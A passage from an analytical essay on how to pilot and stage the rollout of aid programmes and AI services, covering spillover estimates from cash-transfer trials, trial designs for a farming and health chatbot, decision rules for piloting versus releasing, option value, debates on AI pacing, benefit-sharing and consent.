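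The 2 km distance used in Kenya fails this test for spending, income and assets. The shortest distance that passes is 6 km for spending and 4 km for income and assets. Using these longer distances changes the results for neighbours much more than the results for recipients.

| Kenya, change per household per year | Using 2 km | Using Park's distances |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients' spending | +$339 | +$320 |
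| Neighbours' spending | +$335 | +$225 |
| Neighbours' income | +$225 | +$81, could be chance |
| Transfer multiplier | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The neighbours still gained, but the new estimate of their extra spending is a third smaller and the evidence that their income rose is weak. The new multiplier has a standard error of 1.10, so it is consistent with both the old figure and no multiplier effect. The lower figure is more believable because it is close to the 1.54 from a model of idle capacity that members of the Kenyan team built.

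Park's distances may also need revising. For spending and assets, the data still fail a broader test at the longer distance, perhaps because part of the effect reaches everyone in a market equally. Egger and colleagues mention another reanalysis of the Kenyan data, by Faridani and Niehaus, in which the best distance for recipients' spending was only 400 metres.

In India, 20 km remains a good estimate. Park estimates 24 km for total income, 14 km for earnings from the public programme and 26 km for private wages. These estimates slightly strengthen the original conclusion that most of the gain came from outside the programme.

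In Malawi, the researchers plan to use one part of the data to choose a distance between 500 metres and 5 km, and the other part to estimate effects. This prevents them from picking the distance that happens to give the most striking result. But their upper limit is below the 6 km that Park finds for spending in Kenya, so longer distances would be worth adding before they look at the outcomes.

The distance over which effects spread also determines how big the units in a lottery should be. If spillovers reach 6 km, villages 1 km apart are poor comparisons for each other, and if wages adjust over 25 km, a small district may not be big enough. *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (Park and Yang, 2026) shows that researchers who measure only local spillovers can still estimate them correctly when prices are changing across the whole market. To measure the market-wide effect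 too, they need a source of variation in it, such as a lottery between markets.

### What even a good pilot misses

Choosing districts for a pilot by lottery cannot reveal an effect on a national market, such as the exchange rate, because the effect reaches every district. Other effects appear long after most pilots have ended.

Hicks and colleagues describe a follow-up of children who were infants in the Busia communities during the deworming programme. The programme never treated these children directly, but ten years later they scored 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests, about as much as half a year or more of schooling would add. Another follow-up found that extra years of treatment in childhood made women 25% more likely to have attended secondary school. Researchers could find these effects because they had recorded which schools started first. The Malawi team proposed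 surveys one, three, seven and ten years after payment.

A pilot can also succeed because of who runs it. Bold and colleagues tested the effect of extra contract teachers in 192 Kenyan primary schools. The teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations where the charity World Vision hired them, but did not raise scores where the government hired them.

The government was hiring 18,000 such teachers nationwide at the time. The teachers' union fought the scheme in court and through street protests, and the government eventually promised the teachers permanent jobs, which removed much of the incentive that short contracts were meant to create. The researchers also found that the government was slower to carry out the scheme.

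Bold and colleagues could detect the difference because they randomly assigned the organisation as well as the teachers. A distributor that expects a health ministry to take over its service can do the same by randomly assigning the ministry to run the pilot in some districts and a charity to run it in others.

### Designing a pilot for an AI service

The Chiradzulu trial will provide little evidence about AI. Only three of the randomly chosen villages in the researchers' plan received smartphones with the AI tool, which Egger and colleagues say is too few to measure its effects.

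A pilot could measure second-order effects by randomly assigning whole districts to different levels of coverage. Suppose a distributor plans a farming and health chatbot for a country with 60 districts. It could offer the chatbot in no villages in 20 districts, in 30% of villages in another 20, and in 80% of villages in the rest. Researchers would then compare people without the chatbot across the three groups of districts. If crop prices fall or clinics lose patients as coverage grows, those effects should appear in this comparison.

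To detect second-order effects, researchers need to list households and local providers before the launch and follow a random sample of both. Usage logs cover only users, so they cannot show effects on anyone else.

| Whom to survey | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Farmers without the chatbot | Crop prices, harvests, income, how often neighbours give them advice |
| Paid tutors, private clinics and pharmacists | Customers, fees, closures |
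| Shops selling seed and fertiliser | Prices, empty shelves |
| Patients and pupils who do not use AI | Waiting times, lessons, teachers' attention |

The list of providers to survey has to include those that later close. Suppose a town has ten tutors who each earn $40 a week. A free AI tutor drives five out of business, and they now earn $30 a week elsewhere, while the other five still earn $40. Researchers who survey only those still tutoring would miss the fall in average earnings across all ten, from $40 to $35.

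The product can also change during the trial. If the company replaces the model after six months, a fall in clinic visits might be due to the new version, and the final result will be an average across the two versions. The distributor can avoid this by running a downloaded model without updating it. But that model may be out of date by the time the results arrive, and it would be wrong to leave a dangerous error uncorrected for the sake of the trial.

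For a pilot lasting a year or more, recording changes to the service is usually more practical than preventing them. The distributor can log which version produced each answer, along with outages and changes to the instructions it gives the model. It can also ask the service the same few hundred questions every week and keep the answers, to detect changes the supplier has not announced. When an update is not urgent, the distributor can choose by lottery which districts get it first, then compare the old and new versions.

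### When the service is open to everyone

Many AI services are open to anyone with a phone, so nobody can withhold them from a comparison district. Researchers can still randomize help with using them, such as training sessions, cheap mobile data or a version in the local language.

Suppose 45% of farmers use a chatbot in districts that get training and 15% do in other districts, and the maize price ends up 3% lower in the trained districts. If the training affected prices only through the chatbot, each extra 10 percentage points of use lowered the price by about 1%. But if traders carry maize between districts, prices will fall everywhere and the comparison will not detect the drop.

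Wide use of rival services also makes trials less sensitive. If 60% of people use some AI tool in the districts with the service and 40% do in those without it, the trial measures the effect of a 20-point difference in AI use. That effect is a fifth of what it would be if everybody used AI in one set of districts and nobody did in the other, so detecting it would take 25 times as many districts.

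When no lottery is possible, a pilot can compare users with similar non-users, but the comparison does not measure the effect on non-users. *Causal Identification under Interference* (Owusu and Avila Márquez, 2026) examines what such a comparison measures when people affect one another. Even if users and non-users are alike in every relevant way, it gives at best the direct effect on users, averaged over whatever others happen to be doing.

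A pilot can also get the direct effect wrong if people take up a service together. Owusu and Avila Márquez used data from Tuscany to simulate a job-placement scheme that raised participants' chance of a permanent job by 18 percentage points. The estimated effect was correct when people joined independently. It was about 1 point too high when whole postcodes joined together, and almost 16 points too high when a strong regional shock drove people to join.

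Take-up of AI services is likely to cluster in the same way, because neighbours share a phone mast, a school or a local charity. Researchers usually cannot tell from the take-up data how serious the problem is, so Owusu and Avila Márquez suggest calculating how much clustering it would take to overturn a result.

Some effects can't be randomized at all once a service is open to the whole country:

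- the national price of a crop that traders move freely
- the loss of export work, such as call centres, to AI
- a mistake or an outage that reaches every user at once
- a scandal that damages trust in AI in general
- the supplier's decision to raise its price once people depend on it

For these effects, researchers must rely on comparisons over time or with other countries, which give weaker evidence, or on unplanned events like India's 2010 ban on bulk text messages. Collecting prices and surveying providers before the launch at least gives them a baseline.

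### Expanding in stages

A distributor that cannot keep a comparison group forever can still keep one for a while. GiveDirectly has committed itself to building research into each phase of its expansion in Malawi and using the findings in the next. Each new district with a similar design also adds to the sample, which makes it easier to detect effects on large areas. For the invented chatbot, the stages might look like this:

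| Stage | Who gets the chatbot | Pause if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 villages | Doctors find dangerous advice in more than 1 in 1,000 answers they check |
| 2 | 40 of 60 districts, at 30% or 80% of villages | Spending by people without the chatbot falls by 6% or more |
| 3 | 50 districts, with the ministry running the service in half of them | Users' gains under the ministry are less than half those in stage 2 |
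| 4 | The whole country | Any earlier limit is crossed |

By the fourth stage every district has the service, but the districts that started early have had it for longer. Comparing early and late districts then measures the effect of extra years of the service, not the effect of having it at all. The ten-year deworming follow-ups relied on a similar comparison.

The distributor needs to publish the limits before each stage begins. The planners of the 2016 polio vaccine switch did not define failure beforehand, and outbreaks grew for years before anyone formally judged the switch a failure.

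Too many limits cause a different problem. Suppose a distributor tracks 20 outcomes and pauses whenever one of them worsens by an amount that chance alone would produce 5% of the time. If the outcomes are independent and the service does no harm at all, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Tightening the limit for each outcome to 0.25% lowers the probability of a false alarm to about 5%, but real harm has to be larger before it triggers a pause. A better approach is to apply the automatic rule only to a few outcomes where harm is most likely and check the rest without it. The pilot can wait for a second survey to confirm a slow change such as a fall in tutors' incomes, but dangerous medical advice calls for an immediate pause.

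Each limit also has to be large enough for the survey to detect. The smallest change that a survey like Chiradzulu's can reliably detect is about 5%, so a rule to pause when neighbours' spending falls by 2% would mostly be triggered by chance.

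## How cautious should a distributor of powerful technology be?

A distributor can release a benefit to everyone now, pilot it first, or expand in stages. Caution is justified when a harm would be large and hard to undo and a pilot has a good chance of revealing it, but not when people are dying without the benefit and the distributor can correct mistakes quickly. A simple rule captures this trade-off, but people disagree about how to count the harms and who should decide.

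### When to pilot first

Suppose a health chatbot would save B lives a month once everybody has it. There is a chance p that it has a serious flaw, such as telling some patients to stop a medicine they need. The flaw would kill H people before anyone noticed and stopped it. A pilot would take d months and have a chance q of revealing the flaw in time to fix it.

If the distributor releases the chatbot now, the flaw kills p × H people on average. If it runs a pilot first, the flaw does its damage only when the pilot misses it, so the average falls to p × (1 − q) × H. But d × B people die whom the chatbot would have saved during the wait. The pilot is better if

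p × H > p × (1 − q) × H + d × B

which simplifies to

p × q × H > d × B

If B = 100 lives a month, d = 12 months, q = 0.5 and H = 10,000 lives, the delay leads to 1,200 deaths. The pilot then saves lives overall only if p is above 1,200 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 24%. A distributor who puts the chance of a flaw at 10% should release now, because the pilot would prevent 500 deaths on average and the delay would cause 1,200.

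The threshold moves a long way when the numbers change:

| Change to the example | Pilot first if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The chatbot saves only 10 lives a month | 2.4% |
| A three-month pilot with a 30% chance of finding the flaw | 10% |
| Doctors monitor the released service, so a flaw kills only 1,000 | Never |
| The flaw would kill a million people | 0.24% |

The third row shows that a short pilot can be worth running when a long one is not, even though the short one finds fewer flaws. The fourth shows that good monitoring after release can replace a pilot. A company can correct a chatbot's answer in a day, but nobody could recall the live polio vaccine virus once it was spreading between children.

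The rule leaves out some cases. If nobody can fix the flaw, the distributor has to abandon the service, and H should be the deaths minus the lives the service would have gone on saving. If the distributor has one fixed sum to give away, delay does less harm. In Kenya, paying the cash a year later would have saved different babies, though not necessarily fewer.

### What expanding in stages changes

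Now let the distributor give the chatbot to a share s of the population during the first d months, and to everyone else afterwards. Fewer people wait, so the delay costs (1 − s) × d × B lives. If the first stage reveals the flaw, the people in it have already suffered their share of the harm. Compared with releasing now, the average number of lives saved is

(1 − s) × (p × q × H − d × B)

The second bracket is the same as the pilot rule, so expanding in stages has the same threshold as a pilot if it is no better at finding flaws, and both the possible gain and the possible loss are smaller. The main argument for stages is that a larger first stage usually finds more flaws than a pilot, because effects such as falling crop prices and crowded clinics do not show up when only a few villages have the service.

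Suppose covering 20% of people raises the chance of finding the flaw from 50% to 70%. The next table adds the average deaths from the flaw to the deaths caused by waiting.

| Chance of a flaw | Release now | Small pilot first | Expand in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1,450 | 1,180 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2,200 | 1,840 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 3,200 | 2,720 |

A distributor may know only that the chance is between 5% and 40%. Releasing now could then lead to up to 1,280 more deaths than the best choice, a small pilot to up to 950 more, and a staged release to up to 680 more. A staged release is therefore the safest choice for a distributor that can't narrow the range.

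Releasing in stages does not help when a small release can cause the full harm. A virus that spreads from the first village, or a dangerous AI model that criminals can copy, is as bad at 20% coverage as at 100%. In these cases, distributors have to test somewhere the harm can't escape from.

### Why irreversible choices favour waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to build on a piece of wild land whose future value nobody knows. Building is permanent, but an owner who waits can still build later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the value of keeping that choice open, which economists call option value:

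option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

E is the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect by choosing after learning the land's value, and the second is what they can expect by choosing now. The difference is never negative, because an owner who has learned the land's value can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it.

A health ministry might face a similar decision about a telephone advice line run by nurses. Suppose it could replace the nurses with an AI service, but could not rebuild the line once they had left. There is a 60% chance that the AI service would save 10,000 more lives than the nurses in later years, and a 40% chance that it would save 10,000 fewer. Switching now saves 0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 10,000 = 2,000 more lives on average. If the ministry waits a year and learns which case is true, it can switch only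 if the AI service is better, which saves 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,000 more on average. The option value of waiting is the difference, 4,000 lives. If switching a year earlier would have saved an extra 1,200, waiting is still better by 2,800.

If the ministry has only a chance q of learning the truth, the option value is q × 4,000, or p × q × H, which is the left side of the pilot rule. But if the ministry could rehire the nurses after a bad year, waiting would gain nothing, because it could switch now, learn from experience and switch back.

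Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter, adds that both sides of a decision can be irreversible. In the case of climate change, money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and neither can a missed chance to prevent warming. Delaying a health service also causes an irreversible loss if people die during the wait. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. Better estimates of B and H will probably help a distributor more than a refined calculation of option value.

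### Learning by waiting or by use

Some harms appear only with time and others only when many people use a technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that this result depends on how regulators learn. If harms are discovered mainly through real use, faster adoption reveals them sooner and gives regulators more time to react.

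Both can be right about different harms. Wider use would quickly expose a chatbot's rare, dangerous answers, but it would not have revealed the failure of the polio vaccine switch much sooner, because years passed before enough children without immunity had been born.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who learns about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time. The regulator caps how widely a company may deploy the technology at each date, and adjusts the cap as new information arrives. The company may go slower than the cap allows. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns. Among policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

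The company needs a cap because it may gain more than society if things go well. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) states this assumption explicitly. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of benefiting society by 100 and a 40% chance of harming it by 200. Society's expected loss is 20. A company that gains twice as much as society in the good case, and loses the same in the bad one, expects to gain 40, so it goes ahead.

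The proofs assume that nobody can scale a technology back once it has spread. This assumption is more realistic for knowledge of how to make a weapon than for a chatbot, which a company can switch off.

### "Delay kills"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the boldest case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that AI far more capable than people might prevent most of those deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Refusing surgery is also dangerous, and the danger adds up each day the patient waits.

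He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

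Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research makes the launch less risky. In most of his cases the best delay is at most a few years. A short wait is enough if safety research moves very fast, and waiting is pointless if it moves very slowly. The same logic applies to the pilot rule, since a good pilot is quick and a bad one finds nothing. Bostrom favours a short pause before full deployment but warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good.

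The calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk of extinction. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote it as a general argument for speed. Bostrom answered that he thinks the implications of the paper's moral view are worth working out, but does not claim the view is right. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for racing ahead, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

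For an aid distributor, the argument against delay is strongest when somebody has already measured the benefit, as with cash given around the time of a birth. The benefits of AI advice are less certain. In the Nairobi trial, clinicians made fewer errors, but their patients did not clearly feel better. If there is only an even chance that the chatbot in the example saves anyone, the expected number of lives lost to a year's delay halves to 600, and the threshold falls from 24% to 12%. A pilot can also show whether the benefit is large enough to justify hurrying.

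### Do no harm, and answer to recipients

The pilot rule treats a death the chatbot causes the same as one it fails to prevent. Many people think causing harm is worse, and a distributor who agrees can multiply H by a weight. With a weight of 3, the threshold in the example falls from 24% to 8%.

The Nobel laureate economist Angus Deaton objects more broadly to outsiders making such decisions at all. In *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* (2019), he observes that poor Americans can at least vote in the country that runs their welfare system, whereas recipients of foreign aid have no influence over the donors. He also warns that small spillovers, like the neighbours' losses in the village of 100 households, can together cancel or reverse a programme's benefit.

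The philosopher Peter Singer replied to an earlier version of Deaton's criticism with the example of GiveDirectly. Nobody has to accept its cash, and nobody tells recipients how to spend it. That is a good answer for recipients, but it does not cover the Philippine families just above the poverty line, who paid more for eggs even though the programme there never offered them cash.

Philosophers dispute how often aid does hidden harm of this kind. Larry Temkin has raised the worry that it is common enough to make the duty to give much less clear. William MacAskill replies in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* that Temkin has little evidence for conclusions that strong. The cash-transfer studies support MacAskill on the average case, since recipients' neighbours mostly gained or were unaffected. But the harm in the Philippines was serious, and planners could have identified the group that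 suffered it.

### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious or irreversible damage. The best precautionary argument against the pilot rule is that p is often a guess. Nobody had a sound estimate of the chance that a dengue vaccine would damage Filipinos' trust in vaccines in general. A distributor who puts a made-up 10% into a formula may feel more confident than the evidence justifies, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to guess low.

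The usual reply to the precautionary principle is that waiting can also cause serious and irreversible damage, so a strict version would forbid both acting and waiting. Caution can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability.

The principle is most convincing when the possible harm is enormous. If a flaw could kill a million people, the distributor needs to be sure that its probability is below 0.24% before releasing without a pilot, and few could honestly claim to know that. For smaller harms, expanding in stages provides most of the principle's protection with fewer drawbacks.

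### Consequences too distant to weigh

Every choice has effects that last for centuries, and nobody can foresee most of them. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether this makes it impossible to choose on the basis of consequences. She thinks it doesn't in the simplest cases. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a dictator being born in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her. The two possibilities cancel out because we have no reason to think one more likely than the other.

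Cases are harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But those children grow up and have children of their own, and parents may choose to have fewer children when fewer die. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad, and the effect on population could outweigh the lives saved. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's concern that clinics funded by outsiders may make governments less inclined to provide health care, and citizens less inclined to demand it. A free AI health service could have the same effects.

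Greaves explores the idea that in such cases a reasonable person should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the most permissive rule she considers, a choice is acceptable unless some other choice is better at every probability in the range. In the table above, with a range of 5% to 40%, releasing now and expanding in stages are both acceptable. The small pilot is not, because expanding in stages leads to fewer deaths at every probability in the range.

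Not knowing a programme's distant consequences is no reason to prefer delay, because waiting has unforeseeable effects too. No two-year pilot could reveal how a programme will change a country's population or politics over fifty years, so a pilot has almost no option value for effects like these. A distributor can reasonably judge a programme mainly by its effects on prices, wages, health and trust over a decade or so, while admitting that its total effect is unknown.

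### What is different about AI

The abilities that make an AI model useful can also make it dangerous. A model that knows enough biology to diagnose a new crop disease may know enough to help someone spread one. Dennis and colleagues list cyberattacks, automated disinformation and biological weapons among the dangers of wider access to the means of building powerful AI. The victims might live in another country, so starting with a few districts would do little to limit the harm. Limiting what the service can do is more effective. For example, the farming chatbot in Malawi draws on an answer bank of national guidelines, so it is of little use to an attacker.

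The ability to withdraw a service protects the public but puts its users at risk of losing it. Dennis and colleagues note that a supplier of computing power over the internet can adjust or withdraw access as needed. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. A clinic that depends on an online service can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. If a health ministry keeps a downloaded model as a backup, a weak model could still answer routine questions and would be less dangerous in the wrong hands than a powerful one.

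There are also few suppliers. If ten charities build chatbots on one model, a flaw in it reaches the users of all ten, but each charity will probably count only its own users when it estimates H. The supplier or a regulator has to estimate H for all the users together. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) adds that poorer countries increasingly have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, whose governments treat AI as a matter of national security and restrict what companies may share.

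Vaccines and bednets reach people in stages because trucks and health workers can serve only so many places at once. Software can reach a whole country in days, so a distributor has to stage the release deliberately. Because models also change quickly, several short pilots with close monitoring after release suit AI services better than one long trial. Researchers still need to follow a few places for years to detect slow harms, such as clinicians losing their skills.

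### Access and safety in benefit sharing

Proposals for sharing AI's benefits between countries mostly try to separate what is safe to share now from what needs agreement first. Dennis and colleagues recommend an immediate start on digital infrastructure, such as internet connections, and on applications for health, schooling and other development goals. They would leave more ambitious schemes to international talks that include the countries meant to benefit. The forms of sharing differ in how dangerous they are and in whether the giver can take them back:

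| What a country receives | Can the supplier take it back? | Main danger from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from AI profits | No | Small |
| Internet connections and power | Hardly | Small |
| A health or farming service run over the internet | Yes | Small if it answers only narrow questions |
| A strong general model run over the internet | Yes | Cyberattacks, help with weapons |
| A strong model to download | No | The same, and nobody can stop it |

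The case for caution is strongest for a strong downloadable model (the last row). Such a model also gives a country the most independence, so safety and self-determination conflict most there.

Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that sharing schemes are unnecessary because the market will spread AI anyway. If so, a distributor should count in B only the lives that no other service would save. If most families already use a free chatbot, holding back an official one does little harm, but it also protects them less because they are already exposed to the free one's flaws.

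Some proposals would have governments offer AI services to countries that agree to follow safety rules. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines three aims: redistributing the economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Conditional access could give poorer countries a reason to support safety rules, but only if they have a say in writing them. Wiaterek and Snoeij doubt that this will happen by default, because earlier promises to share the benefits of genetic resources and space exploration did little to change the balance of power. They suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, could use their bargaining power to ask for better terms.

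### Who should decide?

In 2026 some AI developers themselves began to ask for a slower pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, added their support.

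In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

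These proposals are about how fast companies build stronger models, while an aid distributor decides how fast to hand out existing ones. Slower development would give distributors time to test a model before a new one replaces it, but it could also delay medicines that a stronger model would have found.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry set the pace. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead. Governments have weaknesses too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as far too slow for AI. Governments can also act quickly in their own interest at the expense of users in other countries, as happened in June.

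For an aid programme, one workable answer is to divide the decision. The supplier knows the most about the model, so it should hand over its test results. Independent evaluators with no stake in the launch can then estimate p, q and H. The people who will live with the result should decide, through their own government or council, how much extra weight to give harm to outsiders, because that is a question of values.

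Deaton's example of eggs in Indian schools shows why evidence alone can't settle such questions. A trial might find that children who get eggs attend more often and learn more. But some Indians are vegetarians who object to eggs, and poultry companies have their own interests, so the decision is political. Deaton also warns that aid can strengthen repressive governments, so a president's approval doesn't prove that the poor approve.

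Anyone in this arrangement could have the power to pause the programme for a month, but a longer pause would need a joint decision. In the chatbot example, an unnecessary one-month pause leads to 100 deaths. That is a serious harm, but a far smaller one than failing to stop a flaw that would kill 10,000 people.

### What can consent mean for a whole district?

A family can refuse a phone or a cash payment, but not a change in the price of maize. In *Are randomized poverty alleviation experiments ethical*, The Life You Can Save acknowledges that effects such as inflation or envy may reach people who never agreed to take part in a study. It replies that research ethics allows some risk. Medical researchers must keep risks low and benefits high, which is a weaker duty than the principle of doing no harm that doctors follow when treating patients.

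Requiring everyone's consent is impractical because it would give each person a veto over everyone else's benefit. If each adult independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, a village of 1,000 adults would agree unanimously only 37% of the time, and a district of 100,000 practically never.

Critics still think it is seriously wrong to go ahead without people's consent. Hoffmann argues that experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent violates their personhood and makes unintended harm more likely. Deaton doubts that consent to a trial can be genuine when aid money depends on it, and notes that American review boards give special protection to prisoners but not to some of the poorest people in the world. But Evans reports that some ethicists think individual consent may be unnecessary when researchers randomize certain services across whole communities.

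A full rollout without a pilot also exposes people to risks they did not agree to, usually with nobody measuring what happens to them, so avoiding trials would not solve the problem of consent. The distributor owes the district much the same whether it runs a trial or a full rollout. It can ask each person before giving them anything, hold public meetings before the launch, and get approval from a local body that residents can vote out. People who will not receive the benefit need a voice in those meetings because they may bear the losses. They also need somewhere to complain and a published list of the harms that would stop the programme.

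Compensation can partly make up for the missing consent. In the village of 100 households, a transfer of 200 from the recipients to their neighbours would leave nobody worse off, and the recipients would still be 300 ahead. The payments would also raise demand, so the distributor would have to keep checking prices. In the Philippines, giving eggs to the young children of families just above the poverty line might have worked better than cash, if the eggs came from outside the village.
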